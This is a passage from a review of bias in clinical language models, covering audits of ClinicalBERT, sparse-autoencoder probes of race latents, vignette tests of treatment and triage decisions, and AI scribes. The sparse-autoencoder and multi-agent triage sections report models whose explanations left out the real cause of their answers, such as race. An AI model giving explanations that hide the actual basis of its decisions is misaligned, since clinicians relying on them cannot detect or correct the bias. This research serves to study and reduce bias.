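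Later work on gender also found bias in ClinicalBERT. Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues examined words for mental disorders, sexually transmitted diseases and personality traits in *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (2022). ClinicalBERT was less biased than BioWordVec, an older kind of model that represents each word the same way in every sentence, but some of ClinicalBERT's links between gender and disease contradicted the medical literature.

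### An audit of race and gender in ClinicalBERT

These studies leave open whether a model copies racial patterns from the notes it was trained on or exaggerates them. Soetan (2026) tries to answer this for the version of ClinicalBERT by Alsentzer and colleagues in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*. The answer affects what developers should do, because better notes might fix bias that the model copies but might not fix bias that it creates or magnifies during training.

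The audit uses 98 sentences taken from MIMIC-III notes. In each one, Soetan inserted eight descriptions, such as "white male" and "black female", covering four racial groups and two genders. A sentence might read "The black female patient requested not to unwrap", with "requested" hidden. The audit compares the probability of the hidden word with its probability when the patient is a White man. For words about behavior and cooperation, the score is:

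score = ln P(word | sentence, group) − ln P(word | sentence, White man)

A negative score means the model rates the word as less likely for that group. For words about patients' decisions, such as "requested" and "agreed", the audit compares the probabilities directly.

Soetan then counted how often each word appeared in notes about patients of each race. The table shows those frequencies alongside the model's significant results for Black patients.

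| Word | Per 10,000 words, White patients | Per 10,000 words, Black patients | Model's probability, compared with a White man |
|---|---|---|---|
| refused | 7.75 | 15.38 | Lower for Black women |
| requested | 4.49 | 8.46 | Lower for Black men and women |
| declined | 5.96 | 8.46 | Lower for Black men and women |
| agreed | 5.17 | 5.38 | Lower for Black men and women |
| agitated | 4.38 | 4.62 | Lower for Black men and women |
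| presented | 41.91 | 50.77 | Higher for Black women |

"Refused" was about twice as common in notes about Black patients, but inserting "black female" made the model less likely to predict the word. Soetan reports that 21 of the 32 significant findings across all groups (65.6%) went in the opposite direction from the notes, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. Soetan concludes that the model mostly amplifies bias instead of inheriting it, and that rebalancing the training data is therefore unlikely to be enough.

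The audit gives good reason to think the model's predictions change when only race and gender change. The results for "requested" and "agreed" are the strongest. The evidence for amplification is much weaker.

Amplification ordinarily means that a model makes an existing difference larger. Suppose a word is twice as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about other patients. A model that makes the word three times as likely for Black patients amplifies the difference, one that makes it 1.5 times as likely reduces it, and one that makes it less likely reverses it. The audit checks only whether the difference in the model has the same direction as the difference in the notes, so it classifies the reversal as amplification and the threefold increase as a faithful reflection of the data. A reversal shows that the model does not match the word counts in the notes, but it does not show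 that the model exaggerates anything.

The reversal may be consistent with the training data. The word counts group notes by the patient's race in the hospital's database, a field the model was not trained on. The audit instead inserts a racial description into the sentence, and real notes rarely contain one. In a separate sample of MIMIC-III discharge summaries, only 4.3% mentioned race. A word can therefore be common in notes about Black patients but rare near the word "black".

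Doctors who state a patient's race often do so in an opening line such as "54-year-old Black woman who presented with chest pain". A nurse may write "refused breakfast" days later without mentioning race. A model that reproduced both notes perfectly could link "Black woman" with "presented" but not with "refused". This pattern may not explain the audit's results, since White patients' notes have similar opening lines, but the audit cannot rule it out. Soetan acknowledges that such descriptions may be rare in the notes and that the word counts ignore context.

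ClinicalBERT also learned from text other than clinical notes. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, further training on biomedical research articles produced BioBERT, and the version of ClinicalBERT in the audit started from BioBERT. A racial association that conflicts with the Boston notes could have come from that earlier text instead.

### Counting the audit's results

The paper's numbers are inconsistent. Its summary gives 32 significant findings, but its methods section gives 17, the same number it lists individually. It compares 20 results with the notes in detail, and 14 of them go in the opposite direction. Some of those 20, such as the ones for "cooperative" and "compliance", are not among the 17 significant results.

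Counting from the 17 listed results does not support the paper's total, but it does not change the main pattern either. One result, about White women, cannot be checked because the word counts are not separated by gender. Of the other 16, 13 run opposite to the published word counts. Five of those 13 involve words with almost equal counts, such as "agitated" at 4.62 and 4.38, so a few more notes could change the direction.

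The counts also seem to come from a small sample. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of about 4.17 per 10,000, the rate that a single occurrence in about 2,400 words would give. By the same reasoning, the 15.38 for "refused" would be about 20 occurrences, perhaps from only a few patients. For "compliance", the paper reports a higher rate for Black patients than for White patients in one place and a lower rate in another.

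The paper reports that all 17 results survived a statistical correction for running many tests. Two of them, though, had p-values of 0.050, which only just meets the usual threshold, so they could have survived only if the correction left out the tests with nonsignificant results. The strongest results would probably survive a correction that included every test, but several of the others might not.

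Whether these differences are harmful is also debatable. The paper treats both a lower probability of "agitated" for Black patients and a higher one for Hispanic and Asian men as demeaning. Clinicians' use of "refused" can stigmatize patients, so a model that predicts it less often for Black women may be avoiding a stereotype. Soetan argues that the model portrays Black patients as less active in decisions about their care, because "requested", "agreed" and "declined" all become less likely. That reading is plausible, but the audit does not test whether the pattern affects diagnosis or treatment.

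A better test would compare the model before and after training on the notes. Zhang and colleagues did this for gender, using sentences about eight subjects, including diabetes and addiction. SciBERT had significant gender differences for two of the subjects before training on the notes and for seven afterward. Most of the changes favored words for men, who were the majority of patients with most of the conditions. For example, high blood pressure affects men and women about equally, but 56% of the patients whose notes mentioned it were men, and the trained model favored men in sentences about it.

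This is good evidence that models can pick up imbalances from the notes they train on, at least for gender. A model can copy the notes' association for one word, exaggerate it for another and reverse it for a third. To distinguish copying from exaggeration for race, researchers could change how often "refused" appears near racial descriptions in the training notes, retrain the model, and measure how its predictions change.

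### Sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to look inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, and a single number usually has no clear meaning on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which most entries are zero:

h ≈ W × z + b

Here h is the model's original list, and z is the longer one, which is mostly zeros. The autoencoder learns the values W and b to rebuild h from z. Each entry in z is called a latent. Researchers work out what a latent represents by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly.

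In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on two small versions of Gemma 2, an open Google model. The existing descriptions of the latents came from general text and did not always fit medical text. For example, one latent labeled as vehicle repairs responded to heart valve replacements in clinical notes. So the researchers had another language model write new descriptions based on hospital discharge summaries.

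They then looked for the latents that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White. The top latent in each model responded to phrases such as "African American", and its activity alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It also responded to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. More troublingly, it responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. The researchers found similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI.

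Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the latent affects answers by artificially increasing its activity while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays. They asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a latent for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

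These increases are too large to take as the effect of a patient's race in normal use. The researchers chose how far to increase the latent partly by looking for settings that produced more "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent. The latent also responds to violence and arrests, so increasing it may have added those ideas directly as well as changing the patient's apparent race. The experiment still shows that the models link race and violence closely enough for one internal adjustment to affect both.

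Each model was prompted to state the patient's race and then explain its answer. None of the explanations mentioned race as a reason. In one example, the model attributed its prediction of belligerence to the patient's stress and medication, although its answer had changed from no to yes only because the latent was adjusted. A doctor who relied on that explanation would not have found the cause.

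The researchers then tried to reduce bias by setting the latent to zero. They first tested this by asking the models to invent patients with particular conditions, and compared it with telling the models to avoid stereotypes. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | No change | Instruction added | Latent set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
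| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The method worked much less well on real hospital summaries. The researchers inserted "African-American" or "white" into each summary and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. On average, describing the patient as Black multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 1.16 for cocaine abuse, 1.20 for high blood pressure in pregnancy and 1.67 for fibroids. Two of these conditions are more common among Black women, but the models were supposed to base their answers on evidence in the individual patient's history.

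Setting all the race-related latents to zero changed the models' preference for "yes" or "no" by less than 3%. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of five tasks, including a test of pain treatment. For cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected, and the model became more likely to answer "yes" for White patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases, information about race is spread across many latents and mixed with medical concepts. Removing it could therefore also remove something the model needs, such as the link between sickle cell disease and pain. For now, sparse autoencoders seem more useful for finding suspicious associations than for removing them. These percentages should not be applied to current leading systems, which are far larger than both Gemma models.

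### Models trained on whole health records

Epic's models learn much as ClinicalBERT does, but from the coded events in patients' records instead of sentences. Comet, the Epic model that Waxler and colleagues describe, estimates a patient's risk by generating many possible futures. If a stroke occurs in 12 of 100 simulated futures, the estimated risk is 12%.

Comet also predicts how many times a patient will visit a doctor, go to an emergency department or stay in a hospital over the next year. In tests on 20,000 patients, its largest version estimated these numbers well. The estimates are useful for planning but, like spending, would understate the needs of patients who have trouble getting appointments.

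The broadest comparison of such models has an encouraging result. In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on 14 tasks, using records from Columbia and from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database. They also trained conventional models separately for each task. The table shows average fairness ranks, where lower is better.

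| Models | Columbia | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Six models trained on whole records | 3.20 to 3.95 | 3.08 to 3.92 |
| Best conventional model | 6.12 | 6.33 |

Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that learning from a large and varied population helps a model represent different groups. They urge caution because they tested few groups and many patients' identities were missing from the records. Their model rankings combine race and gender with how much health care patients use, and the improvement was clearest for health care use. Rankings also don't show the size of a gap, so a model can rank first and still perform badly for Black patients.

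The benefits may not carry over to another hospital. A model trained on Stanford's records did worse at Columbia than the same kind of model trained at Columbia. Columbia's records averaged 118.4 distinct events per patient each year, and Stanford's averaged 28.6. The researchers tested only one model this way, but the result matters for hospitals that serve poorer patients and cannot afford to train their own models.

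Results for individual groups can also differ from the overall ranking. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compared four models that predict illness from clinical text. The model with the best results for most groups in MIMIC-IV had an AUC of 0.50 for Asian patients, no better than chance. When the models are compared by their lowest AUC for any racial group, a fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's open language model, did best, at only 0.56. The models slightly favored Black patients, so a hospital that compared only Black and White patients would have missed the chance-level result for Asian patients.

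Adding information about patients' lives can narrow some gaps in accuracy between groups. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* tested this in a group that was 92% male. Adding social and behavioral information to an older model improved its AUC by 6.3% for women and 4.7% for men. A newer model trained on health records had a smaller gender gap, but both models were less accurate for women.

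*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that most fairness research on these models tests their predictions and pays much less attention to the records used for training. The paper warns that a model can mistake a recording habit for a sign of illness. Software that searches for unusual records may miss a biased habit, because the habit can look normal if everyone shares it. The paper recommends writing down, before training, which patterns count as medically meaningful and which come from how staff collect data, so that clinicians can check the rules.

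## Current language models reading a biased chart

A language model can treat patients unequally because of what it learned in training or because of what it reads in a patient's chart. ClinicalBERT's racial associations came from training, and they stay in the model regardless of which chart it reads. But a model without such associations might still recommend weaker pain relief after reading that a patient "claims" to be in pain. If that wording appears more often in Black patients' charts, the model will undertreat Black patients on average, even if its input doesn't state their race.

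Researchers separate these causes with paired vignette tests, which give a model two versions of a case that differ in one detail. If only the stated race changes, any consistent difference in the answers reflects what the model has learned about race. If only the wording changes, the difference comes from the chart, although the model also learned in training how to respond to that wording. The distinction matters to hospitals because they can change how their staff write but usually cannot retrain a commercial model.

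### Nine models and four invented patients

Huang and colleagues sorted stigmatizing language into doubt, blame and maligning, and tested its effect on nine models from American and Chinese companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note about each of four invented patients, who had sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) or fibromyalgia (widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm). They also prepared 21 stigmatizing replacements for each note, seven of each kind.

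Each note had 15 versions. One was neutral, nine contained one, four or seven phrases of a single kind, and five contained between one and 21 phrases of mixed kinds. The researchers made 128 copies of every version with different names, ages, genders and races, for 1,920 queries per model and condition. The sickle cell patient was always Black, so they varied that patient's sexual orientation instead of race.

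Each model chose one of four treatment options, which the researchers scored by how much care they involved.

| Condition | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | Morphine 4 mg, or hydromorphone 1 mg | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Obesity with knee pain | Continue the current plan | Order an MRI scan, or refer to a surgeon | Both |
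| Cirrhosis | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit to hospital to remove fluid, or refer for transplant evaluation | Both |
| Fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer the drug pregabalin, or complete workplace forms | Both |

All nine models shifted toward less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language, though some models' decisions hardly changed for some conditions. A single stigmatizing phrase produced a statistically significant shift, and more phrases produced a larger one. Language expressing doubt affected the models' treatment decisions more than blaming or maligning language did. The effect was smallest for sickle cell disease and largest for fibromyalgia, perhaps because the fibromyalgia note contained no abnormal test result to counter the doctor's doubts.

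The patient's stated race, gender, age and name had much smaller effects than stigmatizing wording. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because changing a patient's race alters only a word or two, while the stigmatizing versions alter up to 21 phrases. Huang and colleagues also do not report whether the same phrase harms a Black patient more than a White one. On their evidence, a racial gap would arise mainly because stigmatizing phrases appear more often in some groups' charts.

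The single-phrase test is good evidence that one phrase can change a decision but weaker evidence that it often does. The 128 copies of a note were nearly identical, and the researchers used settings meant to make each model's answers repeatable, so even a small shift can be statistically significant.

The models also completed a questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes, with items on empathy, respect and whether the patient was likely to exaggerate discomfort. Scores fell for every model and every condition. Huang and colleagues conclude that the wording damages a model's internal representation of the patient even when its treatment decision is fair. But the wording could lower scores without such damage, since a model that has just read that a patient "overuses oxycodone" will rate drug abuse as more likely. The lower scores could still matter if a hospital uses the model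 to write to patients.

### Phrases that carry clinical information

Because the cases were invented, the researchers could keep vital signs and laboratory results identical, but some of the replacements changed more than the tone. Real charts are also longer and messier than these notes, and stigmatizing phrases about a real patient usually come with other differences in care.

| Neutral note | Stigmatizing note | What else changes |
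|---|---|---|
| has remained abstinent from alcohol for the past 18 months | claims to have remained abstinent | Whether the patient is still drinking, which matters for a transplant |
| stopped duloxetine because he did not find it effective | noncompliant with duloxetine because it "doesn't work" | Whether the drug had a fair trial before the patient asked for another |
| appears fatigued | appears fatigued and irritable | A possible sign that liver disease is affecting the brain |

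A careful doctor might also respond to these differences, though not always with less care. New irritability in a patient with cirrhosis, for example, is a reason to investigate further. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of tone and content, as the 2018 experiment on medical trainees did. Researchers could isolate tone by changing "says" to "insists" while keeping the facts the same.

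A doctor who writes "claims to have remained abstinent" may or may not have good evidence for doubting the patient, and a model cannot determine which from the note. If the doubt is unfounded, a model that relies on it repeats the doctor's mistake.

The scoring also counts more care as better. The top option for the sickle cell patient is 4 mg of hydromorphone, while 1 mg is the high dose in a case from Q-Pain, a public set of pain cases written by a clinician. The sickle cell patient already takes strong opioids every day, so he may well need more. Still, a lower score means the wording changed the treatment, but not necessarily for the worse.

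### Changing only race or social status

Early tests of how models handle a patient's stated race found clear problems. Q-Pain reported in 2021 that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment depending on a patient's race and gender. In 2024, Zack, Lehman and colleagues found that when GPT-4 was asked to invent patients with particular diseases, it stereotyped their race and gender in ways that did not match who actually has those diseases. These models are now outdated, so the findings are mainly of historical interest.

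*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases. Each case appeared once without social details and once with each of 23 descriptions, such as "Black" or "unhoused". Each model answered four questions about every version, for a total of 432,000 answers.

Across all the models, describing a patient as Black, Native American, transgender or unhoused raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The only possible answers were urgent and non-urgent, so the share of urgent answers rose by less than two percentage points. Models recommended more advanced scans for high-income patients and less testing for low-income ones, the opposite of what need would suggest. The largest differences were in mental health assessments. *AI health literacy as a foundation for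 responsible AI in healthcare* reports that in the published version of the study, which used 1,000 cases and over 1.7 million answers, models recommended these assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found no improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on this kind of test. Both models have since been superseded.

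The most careful recent test of racial bias in pain management found almost none. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models on six cases of acute pain, and 14 of them on the 50 Q-Pain cases as well. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name, such as Lakisha Washington. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and average pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases differed by at most 0.17 points out of 10.

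A more lenient correction, applied within each model, left six significant differences. All favored Black patients, with higher pain ratings or more offers of opioids. The evidence on opioids is less precise, and in the Q-Pain cases it could not rule out differences of up to about 16 percentage points for every model and group. The commercial models were also small and inexpensive, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

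The recommended treatment varied far more between models than between patients. For the same White man, one model recommended the high opioid dose 6% of the time and another recommended it 93% of the time. A hospital that checked only for racial bias would miss this larger difference between models.

Other details in a chart can act as proxies for race. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026), GPT-4o mini rated patients' urgency after reading one added sentence about a detail such as insurance, missed appointments or how they reached the hospital. For about three-quarters of the 32 details, the favorable and unfavorable versions of the sentence led to significantly different ratings. Arriving by ambulance made a patient seem more urgent. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than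 Black patients with the same triage level, so a model that relies on this detail would favor White patients without using race.

Some of those sentences, such as one about a patient smoking every day, contain real information, like the phrases in Huang and colleagues' notes. But a study by Jarrett and colleagues that checked triage decisions against patients' outcomes supports the same conclusion. According to Young and Matthews' summary, psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, whereas race, language and insurance did not.

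### Teams of models

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, hoping they will correct one another's mistakes. This cannot be expected to remove a bias that every copy shares. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested teams built from five openly available models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, on 120 cases drawn from real emergency records in Boston.

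Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first answered separately, then read some or all of the others' answers over two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. Four layouts determined which answers each copy could read. The teams assigned each patient a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and the researchers compared their decisions across versions of each case that differed only in the patient's race.

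Five models, four layouts and three repeats gave 60 team runs. In 57 of them, the team rated the Black version as more urgent on average than the White version, and in the other three there was no difference. Discussion widened the gap in some teams and narrowed it in others, and no layout was reliably better.

The consistency is striking, but the gaps are tiny. Averaged over the three repeats, they ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level, roughly equivalent to moving two to eight of the 120 patients up one level. By comparison, the single models' average error against the hospital's recorded triage levels was between 0.71 and 1.04 levels. The 60 runs also reused the same 120 patients, so they are not independent, and a few cases might account for much of the pattern.

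Wang and colleagues consider the gap harmful even though it moves Black patients up the queue, because it makes urgency depend on identity and uses staff time that other patients may need. The objection is sound in principle, but it is hard to know whether the shift brings decisions closer to patients' real needs, because the nurses who assigned the recorded levels may have underestimated Black patients' urgency. Zhang cites a large study in which Black men were 41% more likely than White women to receive too low a priority.

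The models' explanations did not reveal the gap. When the researchers asked two of the models to explain their decisions, 62 of 720 pairs of decisions differed by race, but none of the 1,983 explanations mentioned race.

### Why the direction of bias varies

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what researchers asked the models. In a study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. Such predictions may reflect how much care patients receive, as the care-management algorithm's spending predictions did. A model asked how urgently a patient should be seen is making a recommendation, and it can do so without repeating past practice. "More care" can also mean different things. An urgent bed may help a homeless patient, while an automatic mental health referral may only reflect a stereotype.

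Training may also make models careful when a prompt mentions race. Young and Matthews suggest this may explain the slightly higher pain ratings they found for Black patients. The differences were smaller when only a name indicated race, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

The choice of names can distort a test for racial bias. One model rated the pain of a White man called Greg Baker slightly lower than that of any other patient, but rated the pain of Todd Walsh, also a White man, like everyone else's. If Baker had been the only White man in the test, the model would have seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than White men's. The choice of case also matters. In a trial run that included the patient's own pain score, the models copied that score in 61% to 100% of answers, which left little room for bias to appear.

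Results also vary by country and group. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites a study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, France, in which a model scored cases as less urgent about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, the biases varied with the task. One model, Qwen, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication.

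Random variation can look like bias as well. Many models give different answers when they receive the same prompt twice, so some answers will change between a White and a Black version even if race has no effect. *Instability Floors* (2026) recommends reporting this background rate next to every result. Let p be the chance that a model says yes for a White patient and q the chance for an otherwise identical Black patient. If the answers are independent, then:

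share of answers that change with race = average background rate + (p − q)²

Suppose a model says yes 50% of the time when a patient is described as one race and 40% of the time when the same patient is described as another. Changing the patient's race then changes 50% of answers, but asking the same question twice changes 49% on average. The 10-point bias adds only one point to the share of changed answers. A study that counts changed answers can therefore mistake noise for bias or overlook a serious bias. Comparing how often the model says yes for each group avoids both mistakes.

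### Longer reasoning and instructions to be fair

The simplest remedies change the prompt or the model's settings. Huang and colleagues tried two, each on the model that had shown the most bias for a given condition. One was to let the model reason longer before answering. This reduced the effect of stigmatizing language but did not eliminate it, and in the cirrhosis case it barely helped when the note contained many stigmatizing phrases. Their main test used little or no reasoning, so a hospital that runs models with reasoning on may see smaller effects than the main results suggest.

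The other remedy, having the model rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding on treatment, worked less well than longer reasoning. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that models respond to stigmatizing language without being able to recognize it. Another possible explanation is that the bias persisted because the rewritten note still lacked facts that the neutral note contained. The instructions forbade adding information, so a model could change "in our ED frequently" to "often visits the emergency department" but could not restore the neutral note's account of 8 to 10 pain crises a year.

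Wang and colleagues tried similar fixes for race. Telling the copy that handled the final step of a team's discussion to be fair, or removing every mention of race from its input, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels. By then, the other copies had already assigned triage numbers, which would include any effect of race. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and layout.

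Showing each copy in a team a different version of the patient worked better. When all five copies could read one another's answers, the gap between the copy that saw a Black patient and the copy that saw a White one shrank by 67% to 94%. When each copy could read only one other copy's answers, the gap remained in two models and widened in three.

Hiding the patient's race from every member of the team was much simpler and worked at least as well. The final decision could not depend on race, and accuracy was about the same. This is the obvious choice when race has no role in the decision. It does not address names, ambulance arrivals or the wording of notes, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether their mixed teams can correct for those.

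*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of earlier research, had found prompt-based remedies promising. They seem useful for controlling what a model writes. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 14 models in which adding guidelines on respectful wording to the prompt reduced stigmatizing language about substance use by almost 30%. Changing a model's decisions through instructions is harder, and the newer results give little reason to rely on instructions for that purpose.

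### From one phrase to a gap between groups

Even a strong effect on one patient can produce a very small average gap if the language is rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1.0% of notes about group A and 0.8% of notes about group B contain stigmatizing language. Suppose also that reading such a note lowers the chance that a model recommends strong pain relief by 10 percentage points. If the model reads one note per patient, the average gap is:

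(1.0% − 0.8%) × 10 points = 0.02 percentage points

That is one patient in 5,000. The gap grows if clinicians copy the phrases into later notes or if the model reads a longer chart. The table assumes that a patient loses 10 points whether the model reads one such phrase or several.

| What the model reads | Affected in group A | Affected in group B | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
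| One note per patient | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.02 |
| One note per patient, after clinicians copy each phrase into five other notes | 6.0% | 4.8% | 0.12 |
| 20 notes per patient, with no copying and phrases spread at random | 18.2% | 14.8% | 0.34 |

The figures for 20 notes are probably too high, because real phrases tend to cluster in certain patients' charts instead of being spread at random. Published counts of stigmatizing language already include copied text. If the 1.0% and 0.8% did too, copying would not add to the gap in the first row, but it would put several phrases in the same patient's chart.

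Huang and colleagues found that adding more phrases to a note had a larger effect, so patients with heavily copied charts might lose more than 10 points. But the phrases added to each note were all different, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would respond to six repetitions of "noncompliant" as it would to six separate criticisms or to one.

The effect on individual patients can also be large even when the average gap between groups is small. In this example, every patient whose note contains the language loses 10 points, regardless of group. The gap would be much larger for groups whose notes often contain the language, such as patients with sickle cell disease.

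### Notes written by AI

Language models increasingly write the chart as well as read it. AI scribes record conversations between clinicians and patients and draft notes that the clinicians can edit. Their use is growing quickly in the United States. But in a study described in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*, only 32% of clinicians who used a scribe used it for more than half of their visits. Models also summarize long case records, including in social care in the United Kingdom.

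In principle, an AI scribe could reduce stigmatizing language because it works from what people said in the room, not from an old note. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI drafts with the versions that clinicians signed at outpatient clinics in Irvine, California. A software search for 251 terms found at least one in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed versions, so the clinicians added more of this language than they removed.

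The rates themselves are far too high because the matches include harmless uses of the listed terms. "Control" was the most common term in the drafts, accounting for 6,935 of the 19,877 matches, and it is often harmless, as in "blood pressure control". "Failure" was also on the list and would match "heart failure".

Changes in particular words are more informative. "States" appeared 360 times in the drafts and 1,674 times in the final notes. "Apparently" appeared fewer than 40 times in the drafts and 1,148 times in the final notes. Clinicians also added "poor historian", "adamant" and "unreliable", but only about a dozen times each. "States" and "apparently" can show where information came from, so they do not always express doubt.

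The study did not compare these notes with notes written without AI, so it cannot show whether scribes reduce stigmatizing language overall. It also gives no results by race. A separate study, *Ambient scribe in general practice*, found no difference in summary quality by patients' age, background or education, but quality was lower when patients switched between languages during a visit. That could leave migrants with less accurate records even if the wording is not stigmatizing.

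Summaries carry a different risk because they start from existing notes. A summary can repeat "noncompliant" from a chart, drop it, or keep it while leaving out the reason the patient missed treatment. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a checklist for recording separately whether the original note and the summary contain stigmatizing language. Comparing the two answers shows whether the model kept, removed or added such language.

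Developers may later train new models on these notes, which creates a feedback loop. The Irvine figures allow a rough illustration. Clinicians' final versions still contained a listed term in 83.3% of the sections whose drafts had one, and gained one in 7.8% of the sections whose drafts had none. If s is the share of drafts with a listed term, the share of final notes is:

0.833 × s + 0.078 × (1 − s)

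With s at 21.4%, this gives the observed 24.0%. If a developer then trained a new scribe on the final notes, its drafts contained listed terms at the same 24.0% rate, and clinicians edited as before, the next final notes would reach 25.9%. After many rounds, the rate would level off at about 32%. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the word list is inflated and a scribe's drafts depend on the conversation as well as on its training. But it shows that clinicians' edits can keep adding such language even when each new model only reproduces the rate in its training notes. If clinicians removed more than they added, the same loop would lower the rate.

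Filtering the notes before training might help, but rare language is hard to filter accurately. Sethi and colleagues trained a model to find stigmatizing terms about substance use and tested it on notes from Wisconsin. Its F1 score was 0.98 when half the notes contained such language, but only 0.76 on the full set, where 0.72% did. If a filter wrongly flagged 2% of clean notes, 10,000 notes from the full set would produce about 199 false alarms, compared with 72 notes that contain the language. Reviewing or rewriting flagged notes would be safer than deleting them, because most would be harmless.

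A filter that removes biased wording from a chart leaves biased prescriptions in the record and removes text that might explain them. Hospitals that use AI scribes could, with patients' consent, keep the recording, the AI draft and the clinician's edits together. Researchers could then check whether a doubtful phrase came from the patient, the software or the clinician before anyone trains another model on it.
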